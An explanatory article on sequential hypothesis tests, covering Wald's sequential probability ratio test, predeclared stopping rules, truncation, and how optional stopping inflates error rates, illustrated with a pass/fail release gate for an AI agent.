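# Stopping rules for sequential hypothesis tests and why they are fixed before data collection

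## What is a sequential test, and what is fixed before it starts?

A hypothesis test is a procedure for using a sample to choose between two claims. In the textbook version, the tester fixes the sample size, collects the whole sample, and then analyzes it. In a sequential test, the tester examines the data as they arrive and can stop at a sample size not known in advance. The usual definition comes from *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) by Abraham Wald, who built most of the theory. Under this definition, a test is sequential if it has a specific rule, usable after every trial, for choosing one of three actions: accept the hypothesis under test, reject it, or make another observation.

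Sequential tests are attractive because the evidence is sometimes overwhelming long before the planned end, and a tester who is allowed to stop then saves the cost of continuing. Clinical researchers often use sequential methods. The US Department of Defense, where the formal theory began, uses them less than it could, according to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), a survey for the department's test office.

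Every sequential test has a stopping rule, which specifies whether to stop or continue for every possible sequence of data so far. A rule is predeclared if the tester has written it down and fixed it before anyone sees the data used in the test.

### An AI agent at a release gate

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, is reliable enough to release. The company runs the agent on a series of trials and scores each one pass or fail. It considers a failure rate of 10% or less acceptable and a rate of 20% or more unacceptable. A test whose result determines whether a system may go into use is called a release gate.

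The null hypothesis is the claim that the tester tries to reject. In this case, the claim is that the agent is unacceptable, with a failure rate of at least 20%. The alternative hypothesis is that the rate is 10% or less. So the company presumes that the agent is not good enough, and releases it only if the data are hard to reconcile with that presumption.

The gate makes a Type I error if it rejects a true null hypothesis, which here means releasing an unacceptable agent (a false release). It makes a Type II error if it fails to reject the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, which means blocking an acceptable agent (a false block). The company limits the probability of a false release to 5% (alpha) and the probability of a false block to 10% (beta).

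Under the binomial distribution, a fixed-sample test can meet both limits by running 112 trials and releasing the agent if no more than 15 fail. An agent with a true failure rate of 20% passes this test 4.7% of the time, and the test blocks an agent with a 10% rate in 9.2% of cases. Agents with rates above 20% pass less often, and the test blocks agents with rates below 10% less often, so checking these two rates is enough. The limits don't cover agents with rates in between. An agent with a true rate of 15% would pass about 38% of the time, and the company in effect accepts either verdict for such an agent.

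Results of fixed-sample tests usually come with a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as favourable to rejecting the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis here covers a range of rates, so the calculation uses 20%, the rate in that range that is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. Fifteen failures in 112 trials give a p-value of 4.7% and sixteen give 7.8%, so the cutoff falls between them. Both calculations assume that the sample size was fixed at 112 trials, whatever the earlier trials showed.

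### Fixed, declared, or chosen after a look

Suppose the sixteenth failure arrives at trial 70. None of the remaining 42 trials can change the verdict. The same is true once the agent has passed 97 times, because at most 15 failures are then possible. The company could therefore have decided at the outset to stop at the sixteenth failure and block the agent, or stop at the ninety-seventh pass and release it, whichever came first. One of these must happen by trial 112. This rule gives the same verdict as the original on every possible sequence of results, so both error rates are unchanged, and the test is never longer and usually shorter. An agent that fails half its trials would be blocked after about 32 trials.

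That is already a sequential test, because its sample size depends on the results according to a declared rule. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* distinguishes the termination rule, which fixes when observation ends, from the final decision taken at that point. Armitage, in the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis*, describes a simple termination rule for estimating how common a characteristic is in a population: keep sampling until a set number of people with the characteristic have been found. Some rules, such as Wald's, stop while the remaining trials could still have changed the verdict, and so save many more trials than the rule above.

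A company might instead declare the plain 112-trial test but look at the results after 40 trials. It finds three failures, which gives a p-value of 2.8%. Because this is below 5%, the company stops testing and releases the agent. Had there been seven failures, it would have continued. This is optional stopping, which means using the results to decide when to stop while relying on a test whose error rate is calculated as if they played no part in that decision. The real chance of a false release is then higher than the advertised 5%, and it grows with the number of looks. Wojton and colleagues note that repeatedly testing accumulating data can amount to data snooping, and that the results can be wrong if the analyst doesn't account for the repeated looks.

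Optional stopping can also make a test longer. If a company reaches trial 112 with 17 failures and then decides to run another 50 for a clearer picture, it has based its sample size on the results, just as it would by stopping early.

Different ways of deciding when to stop can produce the same data. A company that reports three failures in forty trials might have planned forty trials and run them all. It might instead have followed a declared sequential rule with a boundary at that point, or checked the results along the way and stopped when they looked favorable. These cases differ in what the company would have done had the data come out otherwise, which can't be determined from the forty scores.

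Stopping early is therefore not a fault in itself. Anscombe (1963), reviewing a book on sequential medical trials, went further and remarked that a planned experiment sometimes ought not to have a fixed size. The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar view of what it calls adaptive designs. Its 2019 definition, which Wojton and colleagues quote, allows "prospectively planned modifications" to a trial based on accumulating data, so the modifications must be planned in advance.

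### The wartime origin

Sampling in stages is older than the theory of sequential tests. In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig published a scheme for inspecting manufactured goods in which the inspector drew a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. They reasoned that a small sample is enough to recognise a very good or very bad batch, so only borderline batches need a second.

The general theory came out of the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that worked on military problems during the Second World War. Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was unhappy with how much firing the standard tests required. He complained that a wise and experienced officer on the spot could often tell within a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that new ordnance was much better or much worse than hoped. He asked whether there was a mechanical rule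 for deciding when to end the testing early. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) recounts the story, which W. Allen Wallis, the group's director, described in a 1950 letter.

This was a request for a declared rule to replace an expert's judgement. An officer who halts the firing when he has seen enough is choosing the sample size after looking, and however good his eye, nobody can calculate how often he will be wrong. Wojton and colleagues describe Schuyler as wanting a rule "specified in advance" for ending the experiment sooner than planned. (Accounts differ on the details of the original problem. In their version it concerned the chance of hitting an approaching dive bomber with anti-aircraft fire; Milton Friedman, as QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes him, remembered a comparison of two designs for a projectile.)

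Wallis worked on the problem with Friedman, a member of the group who later became a famous economist. They made some progress, decided that the mathematics might be beyond them, and took the problem to Wald, who was not enthusiastic. The next day Wald phoned to say that the idea was logical but that he expected any such tests to be less powerful than the existing ones. The day after that he phoned again to say that such tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to construct them. His first report to the government is dated September 1943. The National Defense Research Committee thought the savings were large enough to justify keeping the results from the enemy for a while, and the theory did not appear in journals until 1945. George Barnard was doing related work in Britain at the same time.

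### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Much of the early use of these methods was in factory inspection, to decide whether to accept a lot (a batch of goods delivered together). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) still publishes sequential plans for this purpose. In ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (1991), the inspector draws items at random, tests them one at a time and keeps a running count of defective items. After each test, the inspector compares the count with an acceptance number and a rejection number for that stage, and continues testing if the count lies between them.

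One of the examples in that standard closely resembles the release gate. An agency inspects electrical insulators by testing 65 from each lot and accepting the lot if no more than 6 fail. Lots with 5% defective insulators pass 95% of the time, and lots with 16% defective pass 10% of the time. Building up the test voltage takes time and energy, so the agency replaces this plan with a sequential one that has similar error rates.

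Inspectors name the two errors after the party who suffers from them. Producer's risk is the probability of refusing a good lot, and consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a bad one. Put the agent in place of the lot and the match with the gate is direct:

| True state of the agent | Gate releases it | Gate blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (fails 20% or more) | False release: consumer's risk, at most 5% | Correct |
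| Acceptable (fails 10% or less) | Correct | False block: producer's risk, at most 10% |

Alpha limits a different risk in the example's gate than in factory inspection. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, calls the producer's risk the Type I error and gives it the symbol alpha, because factory inspection traditionally takes "the lot is good" as its null hypothesis. The gate's null hypothesis is "the agent is unacceptable", so its alpha limits the consumer's risk. According to ISO's 1991 standard, inspectors often use 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's, whereas the gate sets the stricter limit on the risk to the people who receive the release.

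According to the current version of ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), sequential plans can reduce the average number of items inspected by up to 85% compared with a single fixed sample. That maximum applies to lots of very good quality. For two-stage plans like Dodge and Romig's, the maximum average reduction is 37%. An individual lot can still need more items than the fixed plan would have used. The standard also lists practical drawbacks: inspectors misunderstand the rules more easily, and they can't schedule the work exactly. If each test takes a long time and many could run at once, testing items one at a time may be much slower than testing the whole sample together.

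### What the tester declares before the first trial

The 2017 standard requires the inspector to choose between single, double, multiple and sequential plans before inspection of a lot begins, and forbids switching from one to another partway through. For a sequential test the declaration has to cover rather more than the type of plan. In the running example it would include:

- The hypotheses, with numbers attached: a failure rate of 20% or more against one of 10% or less.
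- The two error rates, 5% for a false release and 10% for a false block. No theorem supplies these. In Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) the investigator is free to decide what risks of a wrong decision are affordable.
- The boundaries, meaning the results at which testing ends, and the verdict that goes with each.
- The maximum number of trials, and what happens on reaching it. A classical sequential test has no upper limit, and a count can wander between the boundaries for a long time, so ISO's plans set a maximum beforehand together with the acceptance and rejection numbers that settle the matter there. A US military handbook that Wojton and colleagues cite advises budgeting for this maximum rather than for the point at which a decision is expected.
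- What counts as one observation. ISO's 1991 plans assume that defects occur independently. Where one defect in an item is likely to cause others, the standard suggests scoring the whole item as conforming or not and ignoring the multiplicity. An agent that takes a wrong turn early in a task and then makes nine further mistakes because of it would, on the same reasoning, have failed one trial.
- How each observation is scored: what a pass is, who or what judges it, and what the score is if the agent runs out of time or the test software crashes.

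This list leaves out the number of trials the test will actually use, because in a sequential test that depends on the data. It also need not include the tester's private guess about how good the agent is. Barnard pointed out in 1946, in a passage that Wojton and colleagues quote, that an experimenter may use such guesses to plan the work efficiently, and that a wrong guess affects only the amount of work, not the validity of the results.

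A sequential rule needs an agreed score for each trial before it can determine whether to run another, and in practice this causes trouble. Wojton and colleagues report that in defence testing, scoring a test event can take longer than the scheduled gap before the next one, and the interested parties can disagree about what a run showed.

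## How does the sequential probability ratio test reach a decision?

A company can't simply pick the boundaries in its declaration, because they determine the error rates. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is the standard way to set them. The tester computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Testing continues while this ratio lies between two fixed boundaries and ends when it reaches either of them.

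### Running the test on the agent

For the release gate, the ratio compares a failure rate of 10% (on top) with a failure rate of 20% (underneath). It starts at 1. A pass has probability 0.9 if the agent fails 10% of the time and 0.8 if it fails 20% of the time, so each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. A failure has probability 0.1 or 0.2, so each failure multiplies it by 0.5. After every trial, the company does one of three things:

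- If the ratio is 18 or more, it stops and releases the agent.
- If the ratio is 0.105 or less, it stops and blocks the agent.
- Otherwise it runs another trial.

Working in logarithms is easier because it turns the multiplications into additions. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, a TU Berlin chapter for engineering students, gives the procedure in this form. A running total starts at zero. Each pass adds 0.118 and each failure subtracts 0.693. The company releases the agent when the total reaches +2.890 and blocks it when the total falls to −2.251.

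One failure therefore cancels almost six passes. An agent that never fails is released at trial 25, when the ratio reaches 19.0. After 24 passes the ratio is 16.9, which isn't enough. Four failures at the start lower the ratio to 0.0625 and block the agent. Three lower it only to 0.125, so testing continues.

The total depends only on how many passes and failures there have been, so the company can work out the whole rule in advance as a chart of counts, much like the acceptance and rejection numbers in ISO's inspection plans:

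| Failures so far | Release when the trial count reaches | Block if this failure comes at or before trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | – |
| 1 | 32 | – |
| 2 | 39 | – |
| 3 | 46 | – |
| 4 | 53 | 8 |
| 5 | 59 | 15 |
| 6 | 66 | 22 |
| 8 | 80 | 35 |
| 10 | 94 | 49 |

The company that cut its 112-trial test short stopped after forty trials, with three failures. Under the SPRT, those results give a ratio of 9.8, a little over half of what a release requires. The company would have to keep testing, and could release the agent at trial 46 if there were no more failures.

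### Where 18 and 0.105 come from

Wald derived the upper boundary U and the lower boundary L from the error rates with an argument that needs almost no mathematics. In this argument, a is the real probability of a false release and b is the real probability of a false block.

Take any sequence of results on which the test ends in a release. The ratio at the end is at least U, which means that the sequence is at least U times as probable for an agent with a 10% failure rate as for one with a 20% rate. This is true of every such sequence, so it is also true of their sum. The total probability of release for the 10% agent is 1 − b, and for the 20% agent it is a. Hence

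1 − b ≥ U × a.

The same reasoning applies to sequences that end in a block. Each is at most L times as probable for the 10% agent as for the 20% agent, so

b ≤ L × (1 − a).

Both steps assume that the test always ends, so that the company blocks every agent it doesn't release. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, proves this by showing that the chance of still being undecided shrinks geometrically. In the example, eight consecutive failures divide the ratio by 256, and the upper boundary is only 171 times the lower one, so a run of eight failures ends the test wherever the ratio stands. Such a run is very unlikely in any given block of eight trials, but it has another chance of happening in each new block.

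If the ratio landed exactly on a boundary when testing stopped, both inequalities would be equalities. Wald treated them as equalities, put in the error rates he wanted, and solved for the boundaries:

U = (1 − beta)/alpha = 0.90/0.05 = 18

L = beta/(1 − alpha) = 0.10/0.95 = 0.105

The SPRT's boundaries depend only on the two error rates. A company testing for 1% failures against 2%, or measuring something other than passes and failures, would therefore use the same boundaries of 18 and 0.105 at the same error rates. The hypotheses affect only how much each observation changes the likelihood ratio. A fixed-sample test, by contrast, needs the binomial distribution to find its cutoff of 15 failures in 112.

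### Overshoot

The ratio rarely lands exactly on a boundary. In the clean run, it jumped from 16.9 to 19.0, passing the boundary at 18. This overshoot makes the real error rates differ from the nominal 5% and 10%.

The inequalities still limit how far the real error rates can exceed their nominal values. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, list the guarantees: the real Type I error is at most alpha/(1 − beta), the real Type II error is at most beta/(1 − alpha), and their sum is at most alpha + beta. For the gate, the false release rate is at most 5.6%, the false block rate is at most 10.5%, and their sum is at most 15%. So at most one of the two rates can exceed its nominal value.

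Knowing the step sizes narrows this further. A pass raises the ratio by an eighth, so at a release it lies between 18 and 20.25. A failure halves it, so at a block it lies between 0.053 and 0.105. Putting those limits into the two inequalities, as in an exercise in the MIT notes, puts the false-release rate between 4.4% and 5.3% and the false-block rate between 5.0% and 10.1%. Following the undecided cases trial by trial gives actual rates of about 4.8% and 7.8%. The false-block rate is further from its nominal value because the ratio falls in bigger steps than it rises, and so overshoots the lower boundary by more.

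In this example, overshoot favours the company on both error rates, which TU Berlin describes as typical. Fischer and Ramdas are more cautious because Wald's formulas do not guarantee either error rate separately, and many trials must keep the Type I error below its limit. They note that two packages for the statistical language R use the approximate boundaries anyway.

A company that wants a guarantee can use 1/alpha and beta as its boundaries, which here are 20 and 0.10. The inequalities then give a ≤ 5% and b ≤ 10% with no approximation, but the test is slightly longer: a clean run would end at trial 26 instead of 25. Fischer and Ramdas also propose a modified test that keeps both guarantees and avoids the waste caused by overshoot. Before each trial, they calculate how much the next step might overshoot and enlarge the multiplier by as much as the error limit allows. In their simulations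 with normally distributed data, the modified test needed fewer observations on average than Wald's approximate version. The gain is smaller with pass/fail data, because smaller steps produce less overshoot. They recommend the ordinary SPRT wherever the tester can calculate boundaries that give exactly the desired error rates.

### How many trials it takes

The number of trials now depends on chance, so the company can plan only for an average. Wald calculated this average using what is now known as Wald's identity, which is that the average final value of a running total equals the average step multiplied by the average number of steps.

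This looks obvious, but the number of steps depends on the steps themselves, and it might seem that this would spoil the calculation. It doesn't, because the decision to run trial 30 depends only on trials 1 to 29. The result of trial 30 is independent of whether trial 30 takes place, so each trial that does take place adds the same amount on average. (The identity would fail for a tester who could see the next result before deciding whether to count it.)

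For an agent with a 10% failure rate, the average step is 0.9 × 0.1178 − 0.1 × 0.6931 = +0.0367. Ignoring overshoot, the total ends at +2.890 with probability 90% and at −2.251 with probability 10%, which averages +2.376. Dividing this average final total by the average step gives an average of about 65 trials. For an agent with a 20% failure rate, the average step is −0.0444 and the average final total is −1.994, which gives about 45 trials. Releasing a good agent takes longer than blocking a bad one, partly because the company set the stricter limit on false releases, which put the release boundary further from zero.

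At a failure rate of about 14.5%, between the two, passes and failures balance, so the average step is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Wald (1946), in *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations*, noted that the limits he had published for the average sample size were of little practical value in this region, and derived better ones. The usual approximation for a zero average step is the product of the distances to the two boundaries (2.890 × 2.251) divided by the average squared step (0.0816), which gives about 80 trials.

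| True failure rate | Average step | Average trials by Wald's approximations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.037 | 65 |
| 14.5% | 0 | 80 |
| 20% | −0.044 | 45 |

The fixed-sample test with the same error limits needs 112 trials, or about 109 by the usual normal approximation. The sequential test therefore saves an average of around 40% of the trials for an agent that is just acceptable and 60% for one that is just unacceptable. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives a similar figure, an average saving of 50% or more in many cases. Agents further from the borderline need fewer trials. An agent that fails half its trials needs about nine, compared with about 32 under the previous section's rule, which stopped the 112-trial test once its verdict was certain.

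These averages are a little too low because they ignore overshoot, the amount by which the total passes the boundary when the test stops. Allowing for overshoot, the SPRT with boundaries of 18 and 0.105 takes on average about 69 trials for the 10% agent and 51 for the 20% agent.

### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that the SPRT not only saves trials compared with a fixed sample but is also, in one precise sense, the best sequential test. If another test of the same two hypotheses has error probabilities that are both no larger than the SPRT's, it needs at least as many observations on average, whether the null hypothesis or the alternative is true.

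The second half of that conclusion makes the theorem strong. There is no trade-off in which a test could decide faster about good agents by taking longer over bad ones, though the MIT notes remark that one might have expected it. The comparison also includes fixed-sample tests, since a fixed sample is a stopping rule that ignores the data.

The proof starts with a different problem, in which each trial has a fixed cost, each kind of wrong verdict has a larger cost, and the tester has some prior probability that the agent is acceptable. The tester wants to minimize the average total cost. After any number of trials, the best decision depends only on the current probability that the agent is acceptable, because the cost of past trials can't be recovered and their results don't change how future trials behave. So the best policy is to stop when that probability reaches a fixed upper or lower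 threshold. The data affect the probability only through the likelihood ratio, so the policy also has fixed thresholds for the likelihood ratio, which makes it an SPRT. Wald and Wolfowitz then showed that, for any given SPRT, they could find costs that made it the best policy. A rival test with no higher error rates and fewer trials on average would have a lower average total cost, which is impossible.

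The prior and the costs drop out at the end of the proof, so the theorem does not depend on accepting them. Later authors have looked for more direct proofs. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality* (2025) gives one for the symmetric case, in which the two hypothesized pass rates are equally far from one half and the test stops when the counts of passes and failures differ by a set number.

The theorem compares the SPRT only with tests that match its real error rates. TU Berlin overstates it by applying it to the test with Wald's approximate boundaries and the nominal alpha and beta. The gate's SPRT has real error rates of about 4.8% and 7.8%, but the company asked only for 5% and 10%, so a test with error rates at those limits might be shorter, though not by much. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates a lower bound that Wald proved on the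 average sample size of any sequential test with given error limits. The bound has the same form as his formula for the SPRT without overshoot. It implies that no test meeting the 5% and 10% limits can average fewer than 45 trials for the 20% agent or 65 for the 10% agent, compared with the SPRT's averages of 51 and 69.

The theorem also requires the observations to be independent and identically distributed. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a survey of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, explains that the proof fails without these conditions. Lai showed in 1981 that the SPRT is still close to optimal for small error rates in such cases, provided that the average step converges to a constant quickly enough.

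Dependence between trials can make the test's error rates exceed their targets, which is a bigger worry than losing optimality. The two boundary inequalities still hold if the tester calculates the ratio from the joint probability of all the results, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes. They may not hold if the tester multiplies by 1.125 and 0.5 as though the trials were independent. If a batch of trials shares one easy task, twenty-five passes might provide little more evidence than one, yet the gate would release the agent. TU Berlin warns that mechanically applying the method for independent data to correlated data can produce error rates orders of magnitude above the target.

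### Agents between 10% and 20%

The company's hypotheses are ranges, but the SPRT uses only their end points. This does not harm the error rates, as it did not in the fixed-sample test.

A true failure rate between the two rates being tested matters more for the sample size, because the SPRT is optimal only at those two rates. Between them, its average sample can exceed that of a fixed-sample test. The table gives results from *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) for tests of 10% against 20% with equal limits on the two errors. The SPRT figures are for a true failure rate of about 14%, close to where the average sample is largest.

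| Limit on each error | Fixed sample | SPRT, average | SPRT, exceeded 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 | 59 | 224 |
| 5% | 135 | 107 | 410 |
| 0.5% | 328 | 343 | 1,337 |

With error limits like the gate's, the SPRT is still shorter on average than the fixed-sample test, even for these agents, but at 0.5% it is not. The last column matters more to anyone with a budget, because one test in a hundred runs to three or four times the fixed sample. Novikov and colleagues call the SPRT's performance on this measure "catastrophic".

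The company said it would accept either verdict for an agent with a 14% failure rate, and at that rate the two verdicts are about equally likely. Running 400 trials to reach one of them is a waste, but the company won't know that it is doing so.

In 1957 Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest average sample size at the failure rate where that average is largest. The boundaries of this test curve towards each other and meet, so unlike the SPRT it has a maximum sample size. For failure rates of 10% against 20%, with both error rates at 5%, Novikov and colleagues calculate that the largest average is 95 trials and the maximum is 308. The boundaries are awkward to compute, and in 1976 Gary Lorden found a simpler test that does nearly as well. It runs two one-sided SPRTs at the same time, each with a third failure rate between 10% and 20% as its alternative. One can only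 reject 20% and the other can only reject 10%. The company releases the agent if the test rejects 20% first, and blocks it if the test rejects 10% first. The two boundaries are straight lines that converge, so the region in which testing continues is a triangle. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, puts the efficiency of his test at over 98% of the optimum across a broad range of cases.

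### A maximum number of trials

Most companies will want a simpler remedy called truncation, which means running the SPRT with a cap like the one in ISO's plans.

Suppose that the gate stops at 112 trials, so that it never costs more than the fixed-sample test. By then the SPRT is still undecided for about 14% of agents with a 10% failure rate and 8% of agents with a 20% rate. To be undecided at that point, an agent must have between 13 and 19 failures. The error rates depend on where in that range the company draws the line:

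| Verdict if undecided after 112 trials | False release | False block |
|---|---|---|
| Block all | 4.1% | 21.3% |
| Release with 14 failures or fewer | 4.9% | 14.7% |
| Release with 15 or fewer | 6.1% | 11.3% |
| Release with 16 or fewer | 8.0% | 9.0% |

None of these meets both limits. The fixed-sample test meets them with the same 112 trials and a cutoff of 15 because it releases agents only at the end. By the time the truncated SPRT reaches the cap, it has already released 4.1% of unacceptable agents, which leaves less than one percentage point of the false-release limit for the agents still undecided. Releasing at 16 or fewer follows the common practice of choosing whichever hypothesis has the higher likelihood at the cap, and here it would release 8% of unacceptable agents.

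Raising the cap to 200 trials solves the problem, because only about 2% of the 10% agents are still undecided by then. The company can block all of them and still have a false-release rate of about 4.8% and a false-block rate of about 9.5%, both within the limits. The average number of trials is much lower, but the company has to be willing to run up to 200 trials instead of 112.

Blocking any agent that is still undecided at the cap can't increase the number of releases, so it can't raise the false-release rate, wherever the cap is. Fischer and Ramdas make the general point that stopping to accept the null hypothesis never increases the Type I error, though it reduces the chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis. Blocking is the safe default for a gate whose main purpose is to keep unacceptable agents out.

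TU Berlin's rule of thumb is that truncation usually has a negligible effect if the cap is at least twice the average sample under the alternative. For the gate, that would be about 130 trials, when nearly 9% of the 10% agents would still be undecided. Deciding those cases by whichever hypothesis the ratio favours would push the false-release rate above 5%. The rule is therefore too optimistic for this example, and there is little reason to rely on it because the exact calculation is not difficult. For each trial, the tester lists the failure counts at which the test could still be running and the probability of each. The next trial splits each probability between the same count (a pass) and the next one up (a failure). The tester then removes the counts that have crossed a boundary and adds their probability to the releases or the blocks. With pass/fail data, the list never has more than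 about seven counts. Novikov and colleagues publish computer code for a recursion of this kind.

The cap on sample size also lets the tester calculate both error rates exactly for any pair of boundaries, and adjust the boundaries until the rates reach their targets. Fischer and Ramdas note that designers of clinical trials often work this way. Overshoot is then not a problem, because the tester no longer relies on Wald's approximation.

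### What goes into the arithmetic

The company has to choose alpha and beta before it can calculate the boundaries, and the two failure rates before it can calculate the steps. The cap and the verdict given when the test reaches it also change the error rates.

The decision after forty trials with three failures depends heavily on these choices. With a 20% rate as unacceptable and alpha at 5%, the ratio is 9.8, the boundary is 18, and testing continues. With alpha at 10%, the boundary would be 0.90/0.10 = 9, and the same results would be enough for a release. If alpha stays at 5% but the company sets the unacceptable rate at 25%, each pass multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. The ratio after the same forty trials is then 54, three times the boundary for a release.

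## How much does stopping at a favourable result raise the error rate?

For a short schedule of looks, it is easy to work out exactly how much optional stopping raises the false-release rate.

Suppose the company checks its results after 14, 22 and 30 trials and releases the agent as soon as the p-value is below 5%. The p-value is below 5% if there are no failures in 14 trials, at most one in 22, or at most two in 30. An agent with a true failure rate of 20% has a 4.4% chance of meeting the first condition, 4.8% of meeting the second and 4.4% of meeting the third. Any one of these conditions, used alone, would be a fixed-sample test that keeps false releases under the 5% limit.

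But the agent needs to pass only one of them. To find the chance of that, count each sequence of results once, at the look where the company releases the agent:

| Released at trial | What has to happen | Probability for a 20% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | No failures | 0.8^14 = 4.4% |
| 22 | One failure in trials 1–14, then none | 14 × 0.2 × 0.8^21 = 2.6% |
| 30 | Two failures in trials 1–22, at least one of them by trial 14, then none | 203 × 0.2² × 0.8^28 = 1.6% |
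| Any of the three | | 8.6% |

The 14 in the second row is the number of trials on which the single failure can occur. In the third row, there are 231 ways to place two failures among 22 trials. In 28 of these, both failures come after trial 14, by which point the company has already released the agent, so 203 ways remain.

The total is less than the sum of the probabilities at the three looks (13.6%) because many agents that pass by luck would do so at more than one look. It is still well over 5%, although the probability at each look is within that limit.

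A company that checked after every one of these thirty trials would release the same agents as one that checked only after trials 14, 22 and 30, because those are the earliest points at which zero, one and two failures, respectively, give a p-value below 5%.

A company that tests only once, after the planned 112 trials, has a false-release rate of 4.7%. Checking after every trial up to the 112th raises the rate to about 17%. A single extra look raises it much less. The rate is 6.6% if the company also looks once after 40 trials, and 6.2% if it doesn't look early but adds 50 trials and tests again whenever the agent fails the 112-trial test.

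All these figures are for an agent that fails exactly 20% of the time. An agent that fails 25% of the time passes the three-look test only 3.0% of the time.

### The table of 1969

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published the standard figures for repeated testing in 1969. Sanborn and Hills's *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* reproduces the best-known part. These figures assume that an experimenter collects normally distributed data in equal batches, tests after each batch whether the mean is zero, using a fixed-sample test at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result. The true mean is zero, so every significant result is an error. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the same figures for a comparison of two equally good treatments and adds the rows for 100 and 1,000 tests.

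| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the main reporting standard for randomised trials, mistakenly puts the error rate for five interim analyses at "closer to 19%". The correct figure is 14%, as 19% is the rate for ten tests.

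Pass/fail data give lower numbers. Ludbrook, in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, sets the 1969 results for the two kinds of data side by side, with a test after every observation:

| Observations | Pass/fail data | Normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The pass/fail column is for a test of whether two outcomes are equally likely. Five identical results have a two-sided p-value of 6.25%, so none of the first five tests can reject the null hypothesis. Later tests usually have an error rate somewhat below 5% because counts are whole numbers. The blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) re-created the pass/fail figures by simulating 10,000 experiments for each one, and got 17.3% at 50 observations and 22.7% at 100.

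Pocock discusses a real trial that compared two drug combinations for advanced non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. He supposes that the organisers had planned five analyses, one after about every 25 patients. The first three showed nothing much, and the fourth gave a p-value below 10%. By the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, giving a p-value just under 5%. That would be significant at the 5% level if it were the only analysis, but with five chances to reach that level, a trial of two equally good treatments would do so 14% of the time. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, each test would have to require a p-value below about 1.6%, and none of the five p-values was that low. Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

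### Why later looks add less, and why the total still reaches 100%

If the ten tests in the table each used a separate set of data, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The actual figure is 19% because each test reuses all the earlier data. A sample that narrowly missed significance after 100 observations will probably miss it after 101 too.

Repeated testing still raises the error rate despite the overlap between tests. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* (Szucs, 2016) explains why, using forty experiments on an effect that doesn't exist. At the 5% level, about two of the forty are significant. If the experimenter adds one participant to each and tests again, about two are significant again, but not always the same two. An experimenter who counts every experiment that was ever significant therefore gets a false positive rate above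 5%.

The number of new false positives each look adds depends on how much the data have grown since the last one. With equal batches, the data double between the first and second looks but grow by only about 5% between the nineteenth and twentieth, which leaves the result little room to change. Szucs simulated an experimenter who starts with six participants and adds them one at a time. The error rate passes 10% by the tenth participant and 15% by the sixteenth. It climbs more slowly if the first test comes at sixteen participants. Errors also build up early at the release gate, where about three-quarters of the 17% false-release rate has accumulated by trial 57, roughly halfway through.

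The 1969 figures show this pattern at each tenfold increase in the number of tests. Going from one test to ten adds 14 percentage points to the error rate, from ten to a hundred adds 18, and from a hundred to a thousand adds 16. Each extra look adds less than the one before, but each tenfold increase in the data adds about as much as the last. The error rate keeps rising with more tests, though the increases must eventually shrink because a probability can't exceed 100%.

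If an experimenter waits until there is a hundred times as much data as before, the old data make up only 1% of the total and hardly influence the result. The new test is therefore nearly a fresh draw, with its own chance of about 5% of being significant even if there is no real effect. If the experimenter keeps multiplying the data by a hundred and testing again, the probability of getting at least one significant result approaches 100%.

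The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact rate. After n observations, the running total of deviations from the expected value has a standard deviation proportional to √n, and a two-sided 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when the total is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. The law concerns the largest excursions that a single total makes as n grows. Measured in standard deviations, these grow like

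√(2 × ln(ln n)).

The running total's distance from its expected value, measured in standard deviations, has no upper limit, so it will eventually pass 1.96, 3 or any other fixed threshold. A stricter significance level only delays the crossing.

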